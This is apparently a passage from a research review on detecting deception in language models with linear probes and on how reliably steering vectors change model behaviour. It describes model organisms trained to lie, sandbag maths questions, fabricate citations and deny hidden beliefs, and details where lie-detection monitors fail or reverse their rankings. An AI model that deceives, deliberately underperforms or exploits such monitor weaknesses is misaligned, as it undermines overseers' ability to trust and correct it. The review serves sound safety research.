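The most cited result comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, published in February 2025 by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn. They probed Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model from late 2024.

The training data are very simple, as the prompts given in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) show. One copy of each example starts with "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the other replaces "honest" with "deceptive". Both then continue with the same factual statement, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal, which the researchers insert as if the model had written it. Logistic regression learns to tell from the activations which prompt preceded the statement.

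The researchers train the probe on every token of the statement except the last five. The training tokens might include "The blue whale is the" but not the words that make the statement true or false. Because the text is identical in both copies, the researchers aim for the probe to learn what the model intends to do. To score a new reply, they average the probe's output over the reply's tokens.

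Researchers then tested the probe on much more elaborate deception, including role-played characters with a reason to lie and models that deliberately do badly on safety tests. In another test, the model plays a trading bot that receives an inside tip. If it trades on the tip, its manager asks whether it had inside information, and it can lie. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that the probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999 and that it caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a false positive rate of 1%.

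### An error in the threshold

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, reimplemented the method at the UK AI Security Institute. They could reproduce the reported performance only by following the released code where it appeared to differ from the original paper.

According to the paper, the probe's scores are averaged over each ordinary, honest reply, and the threshold is the value that 1% of those averages exceed. The released code instead pooled the tokens from all the replies and used the score that 1% of the tokens exceed. When Cooney and colleagues followed the paper's description, the share of deceptive replies caught on the role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

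For example, suppose we calibrate on 100 honest replies, and all the tokens within a reply have the same score. Ninety-six replies are 100 tokens long and score 1. The other four are two tokens long and score 3, 4, 5 and 6.

Only the eight tokens from the short replies score above 1, and they make up less than 0.1% of the pool's 9,608 tokens, so the 99th percentile is 1. But averaging gives each short reply the same weight as a long one, and the threshold then has to be 5 to flag only one honest reply. Suppose ten lies have average scores of 2, 3, 4, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9.

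| Threshold set on | Threshold | Honest replies flagged | Lies caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled tokens | 1 | 4 of 100 | 10 of 10 |
| Reply averages | 5 | 1 of 100 | 7 of 10 |

The error can also set the threshold too high. If every honest reply had 98 tokens scoring 0 and two scoring 10, each reply would average 0.2, but the pooled threshold would be 10. Correcting the code would then lower the threshold and catch more lies. The correction actually caught fewer, so the released code must have set the threshold too low. The probe did catch 96% of lies, but with a false positive rate above the stated 1%.

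This error doesn't affect the reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999, because AUROC doesn't use a threshold. Rerunning the released code would have given 96% again. The error was found only through a new implementation written from the paper's description.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply. They had already warned in their paper that the threshold was unstable, and that a small change, such as using a different layer, could greatly affect how many lies the probe caught. Cooney and colleagues thank Chughtai, one of the original authors, for discussion and feedback, but this doesn't mean Chughtai agrees with the correction.

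### Lies on request and lies from training

The rest of the study asks whether lie detectors get better or worse as models become more capable. To test this, Cooney and colleagues built a set of about 5,000 replies to trivia questions, with 64 prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that encourage lying. They kept only the questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They ran four detectors on 31 open-weight models, from 2 billion to a trillion parameters:

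- the Goldowsky-Dill probe;
- a new "did-you-lie" probe, which reads the activation where the model answers yes or no to a follow-up question about whether it lied;
- a classifier that uses the model's probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated follow-up questions;
- a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the whole transcript including the model's written reasoning, but not the system prompt.

All four probes tended to do better on more capable models. The rank correlation between balanced accuracy and a general capability index was between 0.41 and 0.71, where 1 means the rankings match exactly. This is good evidence against the worry that probes only work on older, weaker models, but the trend has exceptions. The Goldowsky-Dill probe scored 0.64 on Qwen3-4B and 0.95 on GLM-4.7, but only 0.84 on Kimi K2.6, the most capable of the models. It also scored 0.84 on Llama 3.3 70B, which is near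 the bottom of the index.

These models lied because a prompt encouraged them to. A model that has learned in training to hide something would be more worrying, so the team also made 13 model organisms from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. They wrote a system prompt describing a secret behaviour, collected the model's replies, had another model edit them lightly, and fine-tuned the original model on the edited replies without the system prompt. One organism makes up citations when asked about AI safety, and another deliberately fails maths questions asked in English. A third believes the user is a woman. It uses feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked.

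The table gives medians. The team trained the three detectors separately for each organism.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-you-lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge scored 0.82 on the trained lies. The comparison with the probes unfairly favors the judge, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. They had discarded any training example in which the reasoning didn't clearly show the hidden belief, so the models learned to state that belief in their reasoning, which the judge reads. A model that left the belief out of its reasoning would be much harder for the judge to catch. On Llama 3.3 70B, which answers without a separate reasoning step, the judge scored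 only 0.53 even on prompted lies.

The Goldowsky-Dill probe's balanced accuracy of 0.52 also makes it look worse than it is. Its AUROC of 0.75 suggests that part of the problem is the threshold, which the team calibrated on ordinary chats. But if the two groups of scores followed bell curves of equal width, even the best threshold would give a balanced accuracy of only about 0.68 at that AUROC.

The probe fails on the gender secret even when the model hasn't been trained to lie. When the team gave an ordinary Qwen model the gender-secret prompt, with no fine-tuning, the probe's balanced accuracy was 0.50 and its AUROC 0.68. The did-you-lie probe, by contrast, scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so its drop probably does come from the fine-tuning. The team ran this comparison only for the gender secret.

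### Liars' Bench

Other researchers had already found that how well these probes work depends heavily on the kind of lie. In November 2025, Kretschmar, Laurito, Maiya and Marks released Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest replies that open-weight models had generated themselves, in six settings. According to Cooney and colleagues, both the Goldowsky-Dill probe and the unrelated-questions method had near-chance balanced accuracy in many of these settings. Detectors did especially badly when the transcript alone didn't reveal the lie, such as when a model falsely denied knowing the user's gender.

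Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested whether a better probe would fix this. They trained six types on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, a 2025 model, including a mean-difference probe, a non-linear one and one based on the two truth directions of Bürger and colleagues. Averaged over four kinds of lie and two depths in the model, every type had an AUROC between 0.41 and 0.48. The results depended more on the kind of lie than on the type of probe. Here are the AUROCs for ordinary logistic regression. The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on the same kind of lie it was tested on.

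| What the model does when it lies | Probe at 20% depth | Probe at 66% depth | Ceiling at the two depths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdescribes itself, for example as human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Denies knowing the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Picks a wrong answer to a dangerous question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75, 0.82 |
| Denies knowing how to do something dangerous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94, 0.95 |

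In the last row, the AUROC of 0.13 means that the probe usually ranks the lies below the honest replies. Reversing its output would give 0.87, but someone monitoring a model wouldn't know when to reverse it without labelled examples of the lies they were trying to catch. The probe may rank the lies this way because a model denying dangerous knowledge sounds like one politely declining to help, which is normally honest.

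Reversed rankings have appeared on more than one dataset. In a retrospective on a 2026 lie-detection competition, EleutherAI found that each of five linear probes gave significantly reversed rankings on at least one dataset unlike its training data. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) reports that the winning entry in the competition's track for methods with access to a model's internals had the suspect model judge its own transcript and used that judgement as the score.

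More training data doesn't seem to solve the problem either. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks as probes on Liars' Bench replies from four models instructed to deceive. With the most data and full access to the activations, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.99 on that kind of lie and 0.67 on new kinds. Performance on new kinds held steady up to about 560 training transcripts, then declined slightly, while performance on the original kind kept improving. You'd expect this if the probes mainly learned details of one setting from the extra examples.

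Detectors more complex than a simple classifier have the same limitation. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied, so the detector could use all of the model's layers. They also trained on lies that the models had produced themselves, because critics had blamed earlier failures on artificial training text. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on others. Asking a larger model, Qwen3-235B, gave 0.98 to 0.99 without fine-tuning.

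### What the probes may be detecting instead

A probe that fails on a new kind of lie has presumably learned something that correlated with lying in its training data. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tried to find out what such probes had learned.

The study began with role-play. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B answered yes-or-no questions both as a helpful assistant and as one of 15 characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from *1984*. After filtering by a language model and a human check, 8,916 replies remained.

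Most of the eight earlier probes separated the assistant's true answers from the characters' false ones. But every false answer came after a character prompt and every true answer after the assistant prompt, so a probe could get a perfect score by detecting which prompt came first. When the researchers put the true answers after the character prompts too, the Goldowsky-Dill probe's AUROC on Llama fell from 0.86 to 0.44, and the did-you-lie probe's fell from 0.90 to 0.33.

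They followed up with three datasets, each built so that the true answer has the opposite value of a suspected confound:

- **Likelihood.** The prompt includes a scoring rule that rewards wrong answers, with some worked examples, so a wrong answer becomes the more probable continuation.
- **Persona belief.** The system prompt describes a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but who may or may not say so.
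- **Compliance.** The user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer ignores the format, "(13)", and the wrong one follows it, "[11]".

The table shows AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for some of the probes. The third row is a version of the Goldowsky-Dill probe trained on short role-play scenarios. The fifth row follows the method MacDiarmid and colleagues used on backdoored models in 2024. It needs only one contrast pair, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered with yes and with no.

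| Probe | Separate prompts | Shared character prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill, honest and dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Did-you-lie | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, role-play | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Cundy and Gleave, 129,776 paired replies | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
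| MacDiarmid, one contrast pair | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three confound tests on this model. Nearly all failed the compliance test, most with an AUROC below 0.2, which means they scored a wrong answer in the right brackets as more honest than a correct answer in the wrong ones. The only probe that passed compliance, built from the question "Are you being deceptive?", scored 0.96 on that test and 0.00 on persona belief.

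*The Truth Was Never Gone* gives a reason why a probe might end up like this. If the model is supposed to answer truthfully in every training example, the true answer is always the one the task calls for, so a probe can learn to track either and fit the data equally well. The difference shows only when the task calls for a false answer, as when someone instructs a model to deceive.

The role-play test is open to objection because it depends on how lying is defined. Von Klinski and colleagues label a reply as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as a helpful assistant. By that definition, a model playing a flat-earther lies when it says the earth is flat. They chose the definition for safety, since users receive the same false information whatever the model's reasons. But the Goldowsky-Dill probe is supposed to detect an intention to deceive, and it isn't obvious that a model playing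 a flat-earther has one. The compliance result is harder to excuse, because the shape of the brackets has nothing to do with honesty under any definition.

Their new probe is a logistic regression on simple facts and their negations, much like the truth probes in the last section. They added questions where the system prompt requires the factually wrong answer, which separates truth from compliance and likelihood. Perfect scores on those two tests are therefore unsurprising, as the researchers point out. The role-play results are more impressive, because the probe scored at least 0.90 in all three models and was not trained on role-play.

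All of these results come from the team that designed both the probe and the tests. The team expects to find more confounds, and one of its results supports this. On Gemma 4 31B, the did-you-lie probe passed all three confound tests almost perfectly but scored 0.17 with the shared character prompt. Passing the three tests therefore doesn't guarantee that a probe works, and other researchers need to test the new probe on lies they have collected themselves.

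### A separate probe for each kind of deception

Natarajan and colleagues interpret the failures differently. They argue that there are different kinds of deception, and that organisations should choose a probe for the kind they are worried about.

One study trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B, a 2024 model, varying the honest and dishonest prompts, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and no other factor accounted for more than 3%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the prompts accounted for 71.0%. For anyone trying to replicate a deception probe, a small change to one sentence of the training prompt may matter more than the choice of layer.

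With the original prompt pair, AUROC averaged 0.689 across ten deception datasets. It was 0.98 on a game where the model is told to lie about itself, but 0.52 on deliberate underperformance. The original probe had scored above 0.96 on deliberate underperformance with the larger Llama model. On a set of known facts that the model is pressured to deny, AUROC was 0.374, and a prompt pair about being dishonest under pressure raised it to 0.697.

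Picking the best targeted probe for each dataset gave an average of 0.797, a gain of 0.108. This is optimistic because the researchers picked the best of 23 probes by their scores on the test data, so some of the improvement will be luck. They say it is a ceiling, and when they chose a single probe in advance using separate validation examples, the gain was only 0.032. Their experiments on synthetic data suggest that a targeted probe often does better if you know the kind of deception beforehand.

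Cooney and colleagues also tried training data from this project in one probe for their varied set of prompted lies. Median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Accuracy rose on some models, such as Qwen 3.6 27B (from 0.84 to 0.92), and fell on others, such as Qwen 3.5 27B (from 0.95 to 0.82). This is a fair test of whether the new data make a better general detector, and they don't seem to. It doesn't test the main recommendation, which is to match the probe to a known threat.

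Matching also requires knowing what the threat is. That may be realistic for a company worried that its sales chatbot exaggerates, but matching is less helpful for a model that might be hiding something nobody has thought of.

### Are the test labels right?

The best defence of the probes is that some of the tests may be wrong. To mark a reply as a lie, a researcher has to know that the model believes the opposite. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers often don't know this. Chughtai helped build the Goldowsky-Dill probe, so the paper is the closest thing to a later view from the original team, although it came out before the threshold correction. It raises three problems.

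A model that has learned to give wrong answers whenever it sees a trigger phrase may not be trying to make anyone believe anything. Smith and colleagues compare this to an opossum playing dead by reflex. The backdoored models that MacDiarmid and colleagues probed may be doing the same, so a probe's near-perfect score on them might be weak evidence of how well it would work on a model that plans to deceive.

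**The model may be playing a part.** In one test from MASK, a benchmark for honesty under pressure, the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding a facility full of classified documents, and the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its posture and steady voice, which looks more like fiction than a lie. The insider-trading test has the same weakness, because the model plays a trading bot with an elaborate backstory.

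**The prompt may change what the model believes.** Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model. They found it very hard to get Gemini to admit it wasn't Qwen, whereas telling it to stop role-playing almost always worked with the MASK characters. If Gemini has come to treat "I am Qwen" as true, a detector that doesn't flag the claim is working correctly.

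Cooney and colleagues found evidence of the same problem in seven families of existing model organisms, with little proof that the models hold the beliefs they supposedly deny. An earlier organism that was meant to believe its user is a woman still assumed the user was a man 23% of the time on new tasks. Llama 3.3 70B, the base for many organisms, may also be a poor choice for this work. Before any special training, it falsely confessed to hidden behaviours such as inventing citations on 17.5% to 20% of questions, compared with at most 2.5% for the newer Qwen models.

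Errors in the questions add to the problem. Liars' Bench uses a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous topics, and Cooney and colleagues estimate that about a third of the original set has wrong or ambiguous answer keys. For the Llama 3.3 70B replies in that part of the benchmark, an automated check disagreed with 34% of the "lie" labels and 13% of the "honest" ones. In Hopkins and colleagues' own data, a review by GPT-5 changed about 25% of the labels.

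We can estimate how much this matters. Suppose that the automated check is always right and that a detector separates real lies from honest replies perfectly. Its AUROC against the faulty labels would be

1 − (0.34 + 0.13)/2 = 0.765

because each wrong label turns a correct ranking into a coin toss, and two wrong labels reverse it. So 0.77 would be a perfect score on that data. Moustafa and colleagues' ceiling for the same kind of lie was 0.75 to 0.82, well below their other ceilings. It comes from a different model, but it fits the idea that the labels are noisy.

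But bad labels can't explain all of the probes' poor results. Random label errors pull a good detector's AUROC towards 0.5, and they would have to affect most of the labels to push it down to 0.13. Bad labels also don't explain the bracket test, where arithmetic determines the correct answer. The doubts about labels apply just as much to the probes' successes. If the trading bot is only role-playing, the original probe's high score on it isn't evidence that the probe can detect real deception.

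Cooney and colleagues tried to make the labels more reliable by building models that write down their hidden beliefs, and by checking those beliefs on new tasks. The model they built for maths reasoned about failing on purpose in 94% of new maths problems, some of them disguised as interview puzzles. But proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says already requires a way to detect its lies. A test set built this way therefore contains only lies that could be detected by other means, and it may leave out the lies that matter most for safety.

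## How reliably do steering vectors change behaviour?

Three papers from 2023 made steering popular by showing large average effects. Later teams have mostly reproduced those averages on multiple-choice questions, but they found that on individual questions the vector often lowered the behaviour it was meant to raise. Effects on written replies are even less consistent and depend on the behaviour.

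### The first reports

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, introduced activation addition, which makes a steering vector from a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", without any training. They pad the shorter prompt so both have the same number of tokens, run the model on each, and subtract one set of activations from the other at a chosen layer. They then multiply the difference by a number that sets its strength and add the result to the activations near the start of the user's prompt.

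Their best-known example steered GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters, using a vector made from the word "weddings" and a blank prompt. At the best layer, more than 90% of the steered completions contained a wedding-related word, compared with about 2% without steering. This test is easy to pass, though, because one related word is enough. When GPT-3.5 judged whether completions were about a range of other topics, steering raised the share that were on topic by only 5% to 20%, and it didn't work for "art". The current version of the paper also tests prompts that tend to produce toxic text. Steering lowered the average toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 for OPT, a 2022 model, and from 0.114 to 0.108 for Llama 3, a 2024 model.

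Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, steered individual attention heads. They trained a linear probe on each head to distinguish true answers from false ones, and the best head reached 83.3% accuracy. They then intervened only on the heads with the most accurate probes:

new head output = old head output + α·σ·θ

Here θ is the truthful direction for that head, σ is the standard deviation of its activations along θ, and α is the strength. The intervention repeats at every token of the answer. On the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, it raised the score of Alpaca, a version of the first LLaMA model trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%.

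On TruthfulQA, a reply such as "I have no comment" counts as truthful, so a model can raise its truthfulness score by answering fewer questions. Li and colleagues therefore use a main score that multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. Suppose a model gives 60 true answers and 40 false ones, all informative. If steering turns 30 of the false answers into "I have no comment", truthfulness rises from 60% to 90%, but the main score rises only from 0.60 to 0.63 (0.9 × 0.7).

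The grading is also imperfect. Fine-tuned GPT-3 models grade the answers for truthfulness and informativeness, and when Li and colleagues checked some grades by hand, they found that the models had slightly overestimated truthfulness and underestimated informativeness. More importantly, TruthfulQA covers one kind of error, repeating human misconceptions, and the truthful directions came from its answers too. The improvement on three other benchmarks was smaller. So the doubled score is good evidence that the method makes a model repeat fewer misconceptions, but not that it makes the model truthful in general.

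Panickssery and colleagues replaced the single pair of prompts with 290 to 1,000 contrast pairs per behaviour and averaged the differences to get the CAA vector v. They tested seven behaviours in Llama 2 Chat, a 2023 model, including corrigibility (accepting correction from people) and myopic reward (preferring a smaller reward now to a larger one later). The table gives the results for the 7B model with v subtracted, left out and added. The multiple-choice score is the average probability of the answer that shows the behaviour, and the free-text score is GPT-4's rating from 0 to 10.

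| Behaviour | Choice, subtracted | Choice, none | Choice, added | Text, subtracted | Text, none | Text, added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| Corrigibility | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 2.30 | 2.82 | 4.70 |
| Hallucination | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 2.60 | 3.28 | 3.84 |
| Myopic reward | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 1.65 | 4.38 |
| Survival instinct | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 4.28 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
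| Sycophancy | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.26 |
| Refusal | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 4.60 | 4.62 | 4.62 |

Panickssery and colleagues conclude that CAA works consistently on the multiple-choice questions for every behaviour, which is true if you compare adding the vector with subtracting it. Compared with no steering, though, adding the vector slightly lowered myopic reward and sycophancy. In the 13B model, it raised every behaviour except sycophancy, which fell from 0.63 to 0.60.

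The survival-instinct row is also confusing because the vector seems to do the opposite of what its name suggests. Under the rating prompt, a model that is comfortable with being shut down scores 10, and in the sample reply with the vector added, the model invites the user to unplug it. A team that repeated the experiment knowing only the vector's name could get the same effect and report it as a failure.

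### How averages hide reversals

These scores are averages over 50 questions per behaviour, so they don't show whether steering helped on every question or helped a lot on some and had the opposite effect on others. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested this with CAA vectors on 40 datasets. They used Llama 2 7B Chat, as in the original work, and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, an early 2024 model.

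They measured behaviour with logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities:

behaviour score = logit(behaviour answer) − logit(opposite answer)

If those two answers are the only options, the sigmoid of this score is the probability of the behaviour answer. They computed the score at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line, whose slope is the steerability. A slope of 2 means each unit of strength raises the score by 2, and a negative slope means the vector has the opposite of its intended effect.

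Suppose the slope is +2 for 60% of inputs and −1 for the other 40%, and that before steering the model gives each answer equal probability on every input.

| Inputs | Slope | Probability without steering | Probability at strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +2 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 40% | −1 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Average | +0.8 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

The vector made the behaviour less likely on two inputs out of five, although the average row looks like a modest success, with an improvement about as large as those for several behaviours in the CAA table.

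Tan and colleagues found that on several datasets, almost half of the inputs had a negative slope, meaning that steering moved them the wrong way. Some datasets, including myopic reward, had two separate clusters of inputs, one of which moved the wrong way. Steering worked much better on the dataset about whether a model accepts a change to a neutral new goal, where most inputs were near a high median, though they still varied. Tan and colleagues also checked whether the worst datasets needed steering at a different layer, but the best layer was the same for almost all of them.

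Part of the variation came from the answer format. The same vector could have a stronger effect when the answer showing the behaviour was "A" rather than "B", or "Yes" rather than "No". The letter with the stronger effect depended on the dataset. Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters in the training pairs, which should stop the vector from just meaning "choose A" but doesn't guarantee that it will work equally well on both letters. These differences explained a large share of the variation between inputs on some datasets, but left most of it unexplained on others.

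They also tried the vectors with new instructions in the prompt, such as a user message telling the model to show or suppress the behaviour. Datasets that steered well with the original prompt usually steered well with the new one (rank correlation 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen), though steering was weaker on average. Steering also tended to transfer better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This correlation is weak but inconvenient, since people often want to steer a model towards something it wouldn't normally do.

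In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found the same problem on 36 of these multiple-choice datasets, again with Llama 2 7B Chat. They counted an input as reversed if adding the vector lowered its behaviour score, a simpler test than a negative slope. About a third of all inputs were reversed, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. The reversals therefore don't depend on fitting a line through seven steering strengths. But Tan and colleagues used largely the same questions, so we can't infer from these results how common reversals are in other settings.

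### From answer letters to written replies

Multiple-choice answers are easy to score, but steering is more useful if it changes what a model writes. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) gave an example where steering changed a model's choice between given options but not its open-ended reply. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat to be more corrigible and asked it to authorise a change to a more formal tone. The steered model authorised the change when the prompt included the options "Yes" and "No", but without them it replied that it couldn't change its tone without proper authorisation.

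Panickssery and colleagues had published a reply to the same open question in which the steered model authorised the change. They used the vector from layer 13 at strength 2, and Pres and colleagues used the same published vectors, layer and strength in their main experiments. If those settings also apply to the example, a small detail such as the chat template or system prompt was enough to reverse the answer. One question can't show which result is typical, but corrigibility rose from 2.82 to 4.70 over 50 open questions in the table above, so the failure isn't universal.

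In a more systematic test, Pres and colleagues had GPT-4 write two replies to each of 50 open questions, one showing the behaviour and one showing its opposite. They measured how steering changed the rescaled log-likelihood that Llama 2 7B gave each reply. The table shows the quarter of replies where the unsteered model had the weakest preference for the behaviour. A successful vector should produce positive numbers.

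| Method and target | Rise for the behaviour reply | Fall for the opposite reply |
|---|---|---|
| Inference-time intervention, truthfulness | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| CAA, less hallucination | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| CAA, corrigibility | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| CAA, myopia | −0.02 | 0.05 |

Inference-time intervention did best, which is partial evidence that the original truthfulness result holds on a newer model and outside TruthfulQA. The corrigibility and myopia vectors made both the intended replies and the opposite replies less likely. The likelihood of the opposite replies fell more, so the model's preference still shifted in the intended direction, but by a total of 0.03, compared with 0.16 for truthfulness. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's replies may differ from what Llama would write, so likelihoods could fall for reasons unrelated to the behaviour.

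Reading only the text can also make steering look less effective than it is. In a myopia test, the steered model wrote that it preferred to wait a year for a better car. But just before that choice, it had given "latter" (waiting) and "immediate" the same probability, 0.39, so a different seed could have produced the opposite reply. Without steering, "immediate" wasn't among the ten most likely tokens, so the vector had made it much more likely.

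*Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (Hao, Panda and colleagues, 2025) tested CAA vectors on two 2024 models, Llama 3 8B and 70B. The vectors worked on new multiple-choice questions from the dataset that had supplied the training pairs. But they made no obvious difference on 540 questions the team wrote to resemble what real users might ask, some offering a choice and some fully open. Llama 3 70B rated the replies to these questions. The ratings tended to rise slightly between strengths of −2 and 2, and the replies lost coherence at greater strengths.

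Hao and colleagues also tested vectors made from a single pair of descriptions, as in activation addition. These did poorly even on the multiple-choice questions, particularly in the 8B model. The test didn't exactly replicate activation addition, because they used only the activation at the last token of each description, while Turner and colleagues used the activations of the whole prompt.

The result on the 540 questions is an average over behaviours such as personality traits, political bias and power-seeking. It could hide behaviours that steer well, just as an average over inputs hides inputs on which steering has the opposite effect. The result is strong evidence against assuming that a vector from multiple-choice questions will work on ordinary prompts, but weaker evidence that no such vector will.

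### What predicts whether a vector will work?

Braun and colleagues found two signs in the training activations that help predict whether a steering vector will be reliable.

One predictor of how reliably a steering vector works is how closely its contrast pairs agree in direction. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) computes the vector by averaging the pairs' difference vectors. Suppose half the pairs in one dataset differ by (2, 1) and half by (2, −1), while in another dataset half differ by (5, 2) and half by (−1, −2). Both average to (2, 0). Every pair in the first dataset has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with this average, but in the second, half the pairs have a similarity of 0.93 and half −0.45. If a pair's difference shows which way its activation has to move, the vector pushes half of the second dataset the wrong way. In the real data, datasets with higher agreement had larger steering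 effects and fewer inputs on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

The other sign is how well the vector separates the two groups of training activations. Braun and colleagues measured this with the discriminability index, which divides the distance between the two groups' averages by the spread within the groups. The groups formed tight, separate clusters on the datasets where steering worked well, but overlapped on those where it worked worst.

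The wording of the training prompts mattered less. Seven ways of building the prompt pairs, with and without instructions or worked examples, all produced vectors with a positive average effect, and none was clearly best. Yet vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities with each other of between 0.07 and 0.86. At 0.07, two vectors are almost at right angles, so a vector that steers well needn't be the one direction that represents the behaviour.

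The number of training examples matters more. Vectors computed from 5 to 30 examples varied widely, while different samples of 200 to 500 examples gave almost identical vectors, with cosine similarities above 0.99. Hao and colleagues similarly found little improvement beyond 80 to 100 examples.

In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) suggests that CAA may be unreliable because it adds the same vector to every input, which can't work well if the model represents the behaviour in a non-linear way. The thesis, posted online in 2026, uses the same 36 datasets and the same model as the earlier paper, so it is not an independent replication.

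*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, November 2025) seems to contradict the result on separation. Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, formatting habits and imitations of famous people, and found no significant correlation between vector separation and steering success (r = −0.045, p = 0.756). With only 50 behaviours, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, so the data rule out a strong correlation but not a weak one.

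The two studies measured different things, however.

| | Braun and colleagues | Bas and Novak |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | Distance between averages, divided by spread | Distance between averages |
| Success | Change in behaviour score compared with no steering | Average trait rating of the steered text |
| Task | Choosing between two answers | Writing a reply |
| Model | Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 3.1 8B |
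| Steering strength | Mostly 1 | 1 to 20 |

Dividing the distance between averages by the spread can reverse the ranking of two behaviours. For example, a behaviour with averages 10 apart and a spread of 10 has an index of 1, while one with averages only 2 apart and a spread of 0.5 has an index of 4. A null result for distance therefore doesn't refute a positive result for the index.

It isn't clear whether Bas and Novak measured distance in activation space, because they describe their measure once as a difference in activations and elsewhere as a difference in the trait ratings of the training examples. They also judge success by how strongly the steered model shows a behaviour, not by how much steering changed it, so a behaviour that the model already shows without steering can score well even if the vector does nothing.

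The predictors from Braun and colleagues are therefore better supported for two-option questions in one older model. None of these studies tested whether pair agreement or the discriminability index predicts steering success on written replies.

### What steering costs

Panickssery and colleagues reported that CAA hardly affected Llama 2 13B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They reduced its questions to two options and measured the average probability of the correct one, which was 0.63 without steering. Adding each of the seven vectors gave scores between 0.59 and 0.65, and subtracting each gave scores between 0.57 and 0.64. But guessing gives 0.50, so the largest drop, from 0.63 to 0.57 when they subtracted the hallucination vector, removed nearly half of the model's advantage over guessing.

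Hao and colleagues found that the damage from steering depends on how many examples are used to build the vector. At strength 2, vectors built from a single example lowered the MMLU score by 31% in Llama 3 8B and 60% in the 70B model. With 89 examples, the 8B model's score rose by about 4% and the 70B model's fell by 8%. They conclude that larger models resist damage better, because the 70B model's replies stayed coherent at greater strengths, but the MMLU results are evidence against this.

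In both recent studies, the target behaviour becomes more common as steering strength increases, then less common because the model starts to produce nonsense. On multiple-choice questions, the useful range was 0 to 2 for Llama 3 8B and 0 to 6 for the 70B model. In Bas and Novak's study, coherence and relevance dropped steadily as strength increased. Across all their trials, steered replies averaged 49.3 out of 100 for coherence, compared with about 88 when they used a prompt to get the same behaviour. If that average includes the highest strengths, a sensible strength would reduce coherence less.

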